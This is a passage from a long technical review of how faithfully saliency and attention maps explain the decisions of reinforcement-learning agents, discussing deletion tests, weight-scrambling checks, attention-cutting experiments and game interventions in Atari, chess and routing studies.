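| Q-value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

Maps made with a black square are far better than a random order at finding pixels that matter to the Q-value when the test fills pixels with black, but worse than a random order when it fills them randomly. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with a grey square instead, the score for random filling rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and the score for black filling fell to about the level of a random order. The scores also varied widely between frames.

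The results also depend on which output is measured. With black filling, SARFA was the best method for finding pixels relevant to the advantage, but it was much weaker on the Q-value. In the maps Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never marked the displayed game score, which the other methods regularly highlighted. The displayed score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but helps little in choosing the next move.

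A deletion or insertion test can therefore make the same map look faithful or useless, depending on what fills the hidden pixels. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find maps that would do well in all four versions of the test, but no method produced any.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that needs no filling. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and made a new saliency map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps also closely resembled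 the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that looked sensible.

For reinforcement learning, Huber and colleagues found that most perturbation maps passed the weight-scrambling check, but the blur method's maps changed little when they scrambled the output layer, the one closest to the choice of action. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, largely solved the problem. The problem came from the scoring formula, which also explains why the fish scored so highly in the Seaquest example.

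Attention maps fail the first stage of this check by construction. If we scramble every layer after the gate in Nikulin and colleagues' Sparse FLS and run the network on the same frames, the attention map stays the same while the agent's choices become nonsense. This failure does not show that the trained agent ignored the bright regions.

Passing the check proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing it may also prove less than it seemed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests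 that maps from guided backpropagation and related methods represent the input information used in a decision, not how much each part counted. "Used" is as ambiguous here as it was in Mott and colleagues' description of attention.

### Pictures the game never draws

Most of these methods send the network images that the game could not have produced. The Atari game Seaquest, for example, never draws a screen with one smudged corner. The network will still return 18 action probabilities for such a screen, but it was trained only on frames that the game drew, so it never learned how to respond to a smudge. If the probability of moving up falls when we blur the oxygen bar, the agent may have lost information about its oxygen, or the smudge may have activated units that normally detect an enemy.

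Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring to reduce this risk. A grey square adds its own colours and edges, and a gradient can correspond to changes that no realistic image would contain, whereas a blur mainly makes the positions of things less certain. But blurring still edits the picture rather than changing what happens in the game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists implausible explanations from unrealistic alterations among the common failures of saliency methods, and traces many of these failures to choices that authors leave unstated.

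Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention by what they change. An intervention's class depends on the concept being studied, because a change that is harmless when testing one hypothesis can invalidate a test of another.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example in Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blurring the oxygen bar |
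| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene while the oxygen stays equally low |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the submarine to test its response to depth, which also changes its distance from every enemy |

Saliency methods mostly distort the image that the network sees. A distortion can be what research on causality calls a fat-hand intervention, which disturbs more than the experimenter intended. Nobody can then tell which change made the agent act differently. A semantics-preserving intervention instead gives the network an image that the game itself drew, such as a mirrored scene. If the agent responds to low oxygen, it should surface in the mirrored scene too.

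The most direct test of the oxygen claim is to set the oxygen to full in the game's memory and change nothing else, but this fits none of the three classes. It changes the pixels, the state and the concept, as a fat-hand intervention does, but only in the intended way. Painting a full bar onto the screen doesn't fit the table either, because it changes the oxygen level shown in the picture but not the game state. For one decision, the two tests should give the same result, because the agent sees only the picture. Over several seconds they differ, because a submarine with a painted bar can still run out of air.

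### When the yardsticks disagree

Different methods often give broadly similar results. Beylier and colleagues repeated their Breakout analysis with gradient, smoothed gradient and perturbation maps, and all of them showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks. The exact shares varied between methods. For A2C and PPO, smoothed gradients gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, possibly because noise from the ball and the score display had spread into the bricks.

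A newer study, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), measured both how well several methods agree and how faithful each one is. It examined neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery time windows. These solvers are reinforcement learning agents, although they receive tables of numbers instead of images. During training, half of them could choose stops that broke the limits but lost reward for doing so, while the others could choose only permitted stops. Afifi's procedure applies to solvers trained with RL4CO, a software library for reinforcement learning on planning problems.

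Afifi scored the customers with gradients, then altered the data of the highest-scoring one, which changed the solver's next stop in 46% to 52% of decisions. Results for two other methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, were within two percentage points. But the methods differed in which information they scored as most important. For solvers with an attention-based encoder, gradients assigned about 60% of the importance to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to time windows, the largest share. DeepLIFT gave more weight to the running state of the route.

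The test could not have settled this disagreement because it altered everything about one customer at a time, including order size and time window. Two methods could pick the same customer for different reasons and score equally well. Altering the order size and time window separately would show which one the decision depended on.

The figure of about half also needs a baseline. When Afifi randomised the weights, the same procedure still changed 27% of the choices for the attention-based solvers, compared with 12% and 14% for two graph-based designs. Afifi concludes that part of the importance in the attention-based solvers came from the architecture rather than learning. The scores were gradients, so this is not a test of the attention weights themselves. Altering a randomly chosen customer would also have been a useful comparison, because the highest-scoring customer may often be the one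 the vehicle was about to visit, and spoiling that customer's data would naturally change the next stop.

When an attention map disagrees with one of these measures, the disagreement does not show which is wrong. Suppose the attention map is bright over the oxygen bar and the blur map is dark there. The later layers may have ignored the bar, which would make the attention map misleading. But the blur map would be the misleading one if the bar was still readable through the blur, or if the agent remembered the oxygen level from an earlier frame. If the attention map is dim and the blur map is bright, a small attention weight may have multiplied a large value, or the blur may have created a smudge unlike anything in training. Counting how many methods agree will not show which map is right, because methods that corrupt the image in similar ways can all be wrong together.

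### Measuring dependence and measuring reason

The most direct way to test whether an action depended on a region is to replace the region with a realistic alternative, such as a full oxygen bar painted over an empty one (in earlier frames too, if the agent has a memory). The result always depends on the replacement. For example, an agent that surfaces when the bar is below a quarter may respond strongly to a full bar but not at all to one that is slightly shorter. Blur maps and object masks are useful for finding regions worth testing, and the Interventional Significance Score applies intervention to robot policies. The value score and the raw Q-value measure what the forecast of reward depended on, rather than what the action depended on.

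To show that the agent acted for a particular reason, researchers need several such changes. Some should vary the object or relation in question, and others should hold it fixed while its appearance and surroundings change, as Atrey and colleagues do in their case studies.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that actions are the right thing to measure. They imagine two agents that see the same balls on the screen and both move right, one to catch the middle ball and the other to avoid the left one. They argue that a method that looks only for features that preserve the action would highlight the same features for both agents. Their own method looks for the parts of the image that the agent needs to earn the same reward.

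Their example shows why one action in one frame cannot reveal an agent's reason. But the two agents have different networks, and we can still test how they act when the frame changes. If we remove the middle ball, the first agent loses its reason to move right, but the second does not. If we then put a single ball in many places, an agent that catches balls will move towards it each time, and an agent that avoids them will move away.

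## Do agents with built-in attention act only on what they attend to?

When an agent has a built-in attention layer, researchers can change the attention weights without changing the picture and see how the agent plays. Mott and colleagues did this with their four-query agent and also ran two tests that alter the picture. Together, the three tests are serious evidence for trusting attention maps, although each supports a narrower claim than it first seems to.

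Everything in a new frame has to pass through the attention layer, so in one sense the agent can act only on what it attends to. But softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the agent attends to the whole screen at least a little. The claim that it acts only on what it attends to is therefore interesting only if it can do without the parts of the screen that are dark on the map.

### Cutting off the low weights

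To find out, Mott and colleagues chose a threshold t between 0 and 1 and kept only the weights that were at least t times as large as the largest weight on the same map. They set the others to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to one again:

new wᵢ = wᵢ / (sum of the weights kept) if wᵢ ≥ t × (largest weight), otherwise 0

They ran trained agents on four games, 15 times at each threshold. The table gives the average score at t = 0.1 as a share of the score with all weights in place.

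| Game | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that play does not get worse up to t = 0.1. The figures are compatible with that, but for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man they fit a loss of a fifth at least as well. Still, the agents played roughly as well with the darkest regions cut off, which is good evidence that most of the information they needed from each new frame came from the brighter regions.

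The cut-off is lenient, though. It keeps a location with 11% of the peak weight, and ten such locations together outweigh the peak. How much it removes also depends on the head. Mott and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on a few locations while others spread their attention widely. If a head's largest weight is 0.5, the cut-off removes every weight below 0.05, so at most ten other locations can remain. If the largest weight is 0.01, it removes only weights below 0.001, about half the average for 540 locations, so most of the screen may stay connected.

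The test also doesn't show which of the bright regions the action depended on, because it keeps all of them. Finding out would require removing them one at a time.

*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related test, which masks the picture according to an attention map and measures how accurately one can still predict the player's actions. The relative drop in accuracy was about twice as large for agents as for people. The paper takes this as a sign that agents spread their attention more widely. Another possible explanation is that the agents' maps missed more of what their actions depended on.

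### A blurred frame of Ms. Pac-Man

Mott and colleagues also compared their maps with the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues. They let the agent play Ms. Pac-Man for more than 200 frames, then repeatedly showed it the last frame, blurred at a different point each time. They recorded the changes in the value estimate and the action probabilities, not the raw outputs.

One head's attention map resembled the policy blur map, which was brightest close to Ms. Pac-Man. Another head's map resembled the value blur map, which followed paths further ahead in the maze. Blurring is an intervention, so this match is better evidence that the agent depends on what it attends to than a match with human gaze would be. But Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye and did not measure it. They also had four heads and two blur maps, which gave them eight pairs in which to find a resemblance.

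The two kinds of map match partly because of the agent's design. Where all four attention maps are nearly black, a blur can hardly affect the action unless it makes the blurred spot attract attention, so the two kinds of map will tend to share their dark areas. Mott and colleagues also conclude that the second head "contributes directly to the value estimate", but the comparison cannot establish this. Blurring a path changes the information every head receives from that area, so the effect could have come through any of them. A better test would replace the second head's output with its average over many frames and check whether the value estimate changes.

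Attention maps have a potential advantage over blur maps because they can mark places where nothing is happening yet. In Space Invaders, the agent attends to a spot on each side of its ship, and when a bullet crosses one of these spots, the ship moves away. Mott and colleagues call the spots trip wires. Blurring an empty patch of screen changes almost nothing, so a blur map would not mark it even if the agent would react to a bullet there. However, the evidence for trip wires comes from watching the agent play. Someone could test the idea by pasting a bullet onto one of the spots, and then just beside it.

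### A fish pasted into Seaquest

Mott and colleagues added a fish to frames of Seaquest, aiming to show that attention directly influences the agent's actions and does not merely accompany them. The fish came from the left at the beginning of an episode, which never happened in training. It existed only in the pixels, so the submarine could not destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. It then turned back and fired again.

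This is the most persuasive of their tests. The published example is a single sequence, and a Seaquest agent fires often, but chance or a memorised routine can't easily explain why the agent returned to shoot at the same fish. The example is good evidence that the agent's actions depended on the fish.

The test does not show that the action depended on the attention given to the fish. The layers before the attention layer detect the fish and can spread information about it to neighbouring locations. That detection could both brighten the fish's location on the map and change the values stored around the submarine. If the agent used the values around the submarine, its attention to the fish and its shots would still appear together, because the earlier detection would cause both.

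The missing test would leave the fish in the picture and block attention to it. Before the softmax, the experimenter would add a large negative number to the scores of the fish's locations in all four heads, as *VLA-Trace* (2026) does with robot policies. The fish's weights would drop to nearly zero, and the other weights would still sum to one. The block must begin when the fish first appears, or the agent could act from memory. As a control, the experimenter would block the same amount of attention elsewhere on the screen. If the submarine stopped shooting at the fish only when the block covered the fish, the shots depended on information the attention layer took from those locations. If it kept shooting, the agent got the information some other way.

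### A painted oxygen gauge

Itaya and colleagues also pasted objects into Seaquest, using their agent with separate masks for the policy and the value estimate. Just after the agent destroyed a fish, they put the fish back. Both masks brightened over it, and the agent attacked it again.

Itaya and colleagues also painted a full oxygen gauge onto the screen shortly before the submarine would have refilled its air. This is close to the ideal test of whether surfacing depends on the gauge. They report that the submarine rose to sea level in the next two frames they show and descended in the two after that, and they conclude that the oxygen level contributes greatly to the agent's behaviour. They may well be right, but if the submarine had already reached the surface, the game would have refilled the oxygen and the agent would probably have dived anyway. A second run from the same frame, without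 the painted gauge, would show whether the gauge caused the descent.

The policy mask was dark over the gauge in the first frame after the change. In ordinary play, the mask is bright there when oxygen is low and dark after a refill, so the gauge affects the mask. The darkness may also carry information, because the later layers receive strong features from that part of the screen when oxygen is low and weak ones when it is plentiful. If so, the agent could stay under water because the gauge is full, even though the mask is dark there, and anyone who assumed that dark regions are irrelevant would misread those frames.

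Inverting the policy mask cut these agents' average scores by more than 90% on all six games that Itaya and colleagues tested. On Beamrider, though, the agent with the inverted mask still scored 2,064, compared with 357 for random actions. Some useful information evidently got through, either from regions that were dark in the original mask or from bright ones that the inversion only partly blocked.

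Pham and Cangelosi ran no test of this kind on their newer design. They did take agents trained on one game, Krull or Hero, and run them on the other, and found that the attention maps still highlighted sensible objects. They take this as a sign that the maps are reliable. But an agent has few good reasons for its actions in a game it has never learned, so sensible maps there suggest the attention layer highlights objects whether or not they guide the agent's play.

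### Changing queries and higher scores

Mott and colleagues' agent beat the two variants without queries from memory less consistently than the median scores suggest. They report a significant lead on six of seven games, but their table of final scores supports this for only five. On Enduro, all three agents scored about 275% of human level, and on Seaquest, the variant with fixed queries scored 1,435.9%, against 28.2% for the original agent. The original agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main benchmark, so any one training run is a poor guide to a design's performance.

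These results measure performance, and an agent that plays better does not necessarily have a more faithful attention map. The fixed-query agent's map may even be easier to interpret, because its queries cannot reflect a decision already forming in the agent's memory. Mott and colleagues do not claim that their maps fully explain the agent's behavior.

### Ten patches and their positions

Hard selection removes one weakness of soft attention, because an unselected location contributes nothing at all to the layer's output. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used it in an agent with only 3,667 adjustable numbers. The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide. Using keys and queries of four numbers each, every patch then divides a total weight of 1 among all the patches, including itself.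 Tang and colleagues compare this to voting. The importance of patch j is the sum of the weights it receives:

importanceⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

The agent selects the ten most important patches and passes their positions to a small recurrent network, the controller, which chooses the action. The controller therefore receives 20 numbers per frame and none of the patches' contents. Ordinary gradient training can't handle an all-or-nothing choice of patches, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method that tests many variants of the agent and moves towards those that score well. The agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game, which counts as solved at 900, and 1,125 in a Doom task about dodging fireballs, which counts as solved at 750.

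The design guarantees that the agent acts the same way on two frames if they lead to the same ten positions in the same order and the controller's memory is the same, however much the rest of the picture differs. A position with a small weight cannot influence the action through a large value, because the controller receives neither weights nor values.

The guarantee applies only after the agent selects patches, and every patch affects that selection. If the agent selects one of three patches, the other two still influence which one it selects.

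| Weight given by | To the turn marker | To the road edge | To the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn marker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Road edge | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Importance | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The agent selects the turn marker. Suppose we repaint the grass so that it gives a weight of 0.3 to the marker and 0.6 to the road edge, and the other weights stay the same. The marker's importance falls to 1.1 and the edge's rises to 1.6, so the agent selects the edge. The grass has the lowest importance both times, but repainting it changes what the controller receives and could change the action.

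This influence seems to be small in ordinary scenes. When Tang and colleagues slightly changed the colours of the road and the grass, the trained agent still averaged 866 points. It averaged 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen and 898 with a red blob in the background. But they acknowledge that they chose changes that suit this kind of agent and left the important objects unchanged.

Tang and colleagues also trained new agents on a harder version of the racing game, with random noise in place of the grass. These agents selected only patches of noise and never the road, but they still averaged 452 points with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy. Presumably the controller located the road from the places where no noise patch appeared. If so, the steering depended on the road even though the attention map never highlighted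 it.

Even a selected patch may have no effect on the action. In Doom, the agent often selects patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses them as anchors for estimating the distance to the fireballs. But the panel never moves, so its position gives the controller no new information. Perhaps panel patches fill places in the top ten not taken by fireballs, so that their number indicates how many fireballs there are. Or the controller may ignore them. Changing only their coordinates before they reach the controller could show whether they affect the action.

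These maps can still be very useful for finding errors. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent's attention moved to the fake lane and the car drove onto it. The map correctly showed what had misled the agent. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) adapts the method to select object-like regions instead of square patches, which should make the selections easier to read. But this change alone would not stop unselected regions from influencing the choice.

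### Cutting one attention weight in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran a close counterpart of the test missing from the fish experiment in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's usual search. The network learned by supervised training on searches made by an earlier version, so its connection to reinforcement learning is indirect. It is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one from every square of the board to every square.

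Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. They suspected that one head in layer 12 helps the network look ahead. It seemed to carry information from the square where the player's next move should land to the square where the current move lands. They set the single weight for this transfer to zero and left the board and every other weight unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

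That comparison provides the control that the fish experiment lacks, and it shows that in some puzzles the network's output depended on one particular transfer of information. The attention map alone would have been an unreliable guide to that transfer, since its weight was the largest in the head in only 29.8% of the puzzles. By layer 12, the numbers stored for a square can reflect the whole board, so the network wasn't necessarily responding to the piece on that square. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the same head's role varies considerably between sets of puzzles.

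Another way to test an attention weight is to change it in steps. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) did this with four language models choosing a software tool for a task. The more attention to the correct tool was raised, the more likely the models were to choose it, with rank correlations between 0.857 and 0.964. Raising attention to a wrong tool made the correct choice less likely. The paper argues that Jain and Wallace's objection to attention as explanation does not apply, because the experiment manipulates attention instead of observing it. The results show that attention can change a choice, but not whether a model made its original choice because of its original attention. Testing that would mean reducing the attention that was already there.

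### When later layers overrule attention

Even a weight proven to affect the output may not explain the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the chess network's intermediate results straight to its output stage to see which move it favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the full network chose another.

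Repeating the single-weight test on these puzzles showed that the same transfer still supported the correct move. In 61.6% of them, removing that one weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095. So the attention layer was delivering relevant information that raised the probability of the correct move, but the network played a different one. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still in first place after the last attention layer. In those, the final feed-forward layer changed the choice. That layer has no attention weights, so no attention map could show what caused the change. Similarly, *STAR* (2026) edited the internal numbers of a robot policy's network and found that the attention maps hardly changed.

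Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because the correct move often began a sacrifice and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. To test this, they shifted the numbers inside the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

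## Do explanations read from saliency maps survive changes to the game?

Suppose someone watches a saliency map and concludes that a Breakout agent aims at holes in the wall. If that is right, the agent should also aim at holes that weren't in the video, such as one in another part of the wall. Researchers can test this by changing the game itself, so that the agent receives a normally rendered image of an unusual situation. Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations this way, after surveying the conclusions other researchers had drawn from saliency maps.

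### What authors concluded from the maps

Among 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with additional experimental evidence.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
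|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The sample is lopsided because 17 of the 21 gradient claims come from Yang and colleagues' 2018 paper on RS-Rainbow. That agent has an attention module, and its maps mark the patch that corresponds to the strongest attention weight. If we include those claims, 26 of the 46 concern built-in attention, and none of them came with a test.

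Some of the claims are hard to test as written. Yang and colleagues noticed that their agent's attention in the racing game Enduro moved from the cars to the mileage board when the agent had 13 cars left to pass, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another paper described a Seaquest diver as "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim. One could at least test a narrower version of the diver claim by replacing the diver with an enemy and checking whether the agent acts the same way.

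Two of the three claims with evidence come from 2019 work by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and made its usual moves. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, and when they inverted the triangular formation of invaders, it kept shooting from there and failed to clear them. Both explanations survived the change to the game, but both were that the agent had learned something narrow. The third claim, by Rupprecht and colleagues, is about the Seaquest agent that suffocated.

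### A claim that can fail

Written out, the template that Atrey and colleagues recommend for every explanation is:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

Here X is something a person can name in the picture, R is whatever the network computes from the pixels, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. The test relies on a trained network staying fixed. If a bright patch reflects a learned representation of X, X should stay about as bright when the game changes in a way that leaves X intact.

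They changed the game with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They then made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same altered situations, and measured an object's saliency as the map's average brightness in a box around the object.

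### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Good human Breakout players and strong agents both knock a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues published a Breakout sequence in which the value map lights up over the far left of the wall and stays bright there for the next 70 frames. They describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

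Atrey and colleagues tested the popular hypothesis that salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. They took a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map and shifted the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became less bright when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the wall, ball and paddle together. The pattern around the tunnel was different again, and they conclude that the tunnel's brightness depends heavily on its location.

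This case appears only in plots, without a summary statistic, so it is hard to say how large the effect was. More fundamentally, it is unclear whether the brightness should have stayed constant. A ball heading right may be unable to reach a tunnel on the left, in which case even an agent that aims at tunnels has little reason to respond to it yet. Mirroring everything removes this objection, because the ball is then as well placed to reach the new tunnel as it was to reach the old one.

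But an agent may also have learned to dig in one place. The fully connected layer of a standard Atari network has separate weights for each location, so the network can learn to respond to a tunnel on the left without learning to respond to one on the right. Such an agent would aim at its usual tunnel and ignore others. The mirrored frames count against the explanation that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but not against the explanation that it aims at a tunnel in its usual place. Atrey and colleagues say only that the popular hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

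Some game-playing networks depend surprisingly heavily on exact positions. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, moved the shields in Space Invaders to the right by a distance that people often fail to notice. A one-pixel shift cut the typical score of their DQN agents from 4,173 to 1,314, and a three-pixel shift cut it to 475. PPO agents hardly reacted to a one-pixel shift, scoring 1,406 before and 1,533 after. For agents like the DQN ones, we should expect a saliency map to change when objects move.

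The tunnel's brightness on the map can also change while the agent's choice depends on the tunnel as much as before. Suppose an agent picks whichever of two moves has the higher output. In the original frame, the outputs are 3 for left and 1.5 for right, and blurring the tunnel lowers left to 1. After we move the tunnel, the outputs are 2 for left and 1.5 for right, and blurring the tunnel again lowers left to 1. In both frames, the blur makes the agent go right instead of left. But Greydanus and colleagues' formula gives the tunnel a score of ½ × 2² = 2 in the first frame and ½ × 1² = 0.5 in the second, so the tunnel is a quarter as bright in the second map.

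The hypothesis predicts that the agent will send the ball into tunnels, but the Breakout case doesn't measure how often it does. A direct test would put tunnels in many places and compare how often the agent sends the ball into them with how often the ball goes to the same spots when the wall is whole.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure on the saliency maps for this game. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent used the score to track its progress along a memorised route, since the game is deterministic and the score rises predictably.

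They altered the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. The agents earned less reward under every alteration, usually because they died early. The brightness of the score, however, followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. For each alteration they correlated the change in reward with the change in brightness:

| Alteration of the score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
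|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but their table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little, because the correlations are weak either way and successive steps of a game are not independent observations. The procedure may also have inflated the correlations. When an agent died, the researchers froze its reward and set its saliency to zero, so early deaths lowered both.

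They conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that similar maps can accompany good and bad play. That conclusion is fair, and this case is the most useful of the three because it measures what the agent did. But the result also partly supports the maps. The maps were bright over the score, and changing the score made the agents play worse, so their actions did depend on it, which few people would have guessed from the rules of the game. The maps did not show how the agents used the score.

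The experiment also does not show whether the agent uses the score to guide its route. An agent that does should get lost when the score is wrong, but so might an agent that is confused by digits it has never seen at that stage of the board. One could test this by setting the score to the value it normally has at a later junction and checking whether the agent makes the turn it normally makes there.

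### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies in Amidar seemed to grow brighter on the saliency map as they came near the player. The obvious explanation is that the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues first measured each enemy's distance from the player and its brightness over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player and further away. A negative correlation in the table means that nearer enemies were brighter.

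| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the pattern people thought they saw in the object maps was not there. Enemy 4 is an exception. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2, but the p-value it gives, 0.35, would fit a correlation of −0.03 over 1,000 frames, so enemy 2 is probably not an exception.

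They say the perturbation maps support the same conclusion, but in ordinary play all five correlations between enemy distance and brightness on those maps are negative and highly significant, so nearer enemies were slightly brighter. The causal link mostly disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies. This illustrates their general point better than the conclusion they draw, because a real correlation in ordinary play did not predict what would happen after an intervention.

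The second half of the experiment is also less certain than the first. Judging from the p-values, some of the enemies had little more than a hundred observations. Enemy 1, which had the most, still showed a weak effect in the expected direction (p = 0.01). Distance on the screen may also be a poor measure of danger, since a nearby enemy in another passage can be harmless. Atrey and colleagues again measured how bright the enemies were in the saliency maps, without checking whether the agent avoided them.

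### An agent without attention

Atrey and colleagues studied agents with an ordinary convolutional network and no attention layer, using post-hoc saliency maps. Their experiments refute the practice of naming the object under a bright patch and inferring what the agent has learned about it. People read attention maps the same way, so the warning applies to them too. But the experiments did not measure how often attention weights mislead, so the figure of 0.041 to 0.274 does not describe the reliability of built-in attention.

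The same tests would work on an agent with attention. For example, they could test the different interpretations that Nikulin and colleagues gave two of their Breakout agents. Dense FLS attends to the end of a tunnel as soon as it is complete, which they take to suggest that it treats shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. Sparse FLS attends to the upper part of the screen after breaking several bricks there, and they speculate that it has no concept of a tunnel and just aims wherever it has already struck. An experimenter could remove a few upper bricks without opening a tunnel. If both interpretations are right, only Sparse FLS should then aim at the gap.

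Agents with a memory, such as Mott and colleagues' four-query agent, are harder to test this way. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because these can remember what they saw before the change. Pasting a fish into Seaquest avoided part of this difficulty, because the fish was there from the start of the episode.

### What people infer from a map

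Greydanus and colleagues tested whether maps help people notice when an agent plays well for the wrong reasons. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints, and a control set with random hints. Both sets played at or above human level, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. In all three games tested, the perturbation maps of the first set highlighted the hints.

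Thirty-one students then watched videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (correct) | Agent with hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video and map | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

Seven students switched to the right answer after seeing the maps. Before seeing them, 67.7% of the students said that the first agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards the same percentage said that it mainly used the hint pixels. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may explain some of the improvement.

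The study is good evidence that a map can expose a cue that obviously doesn't belong in the game. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is also the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps, because they had planted the cue themselves. The students' task was easy in one respect, since a bright patch over some green dots at the edge of the screen looks wrong to anybody. If an agent's shortcut relies on an object that a sensible player would watch, the map will look normal.

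### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

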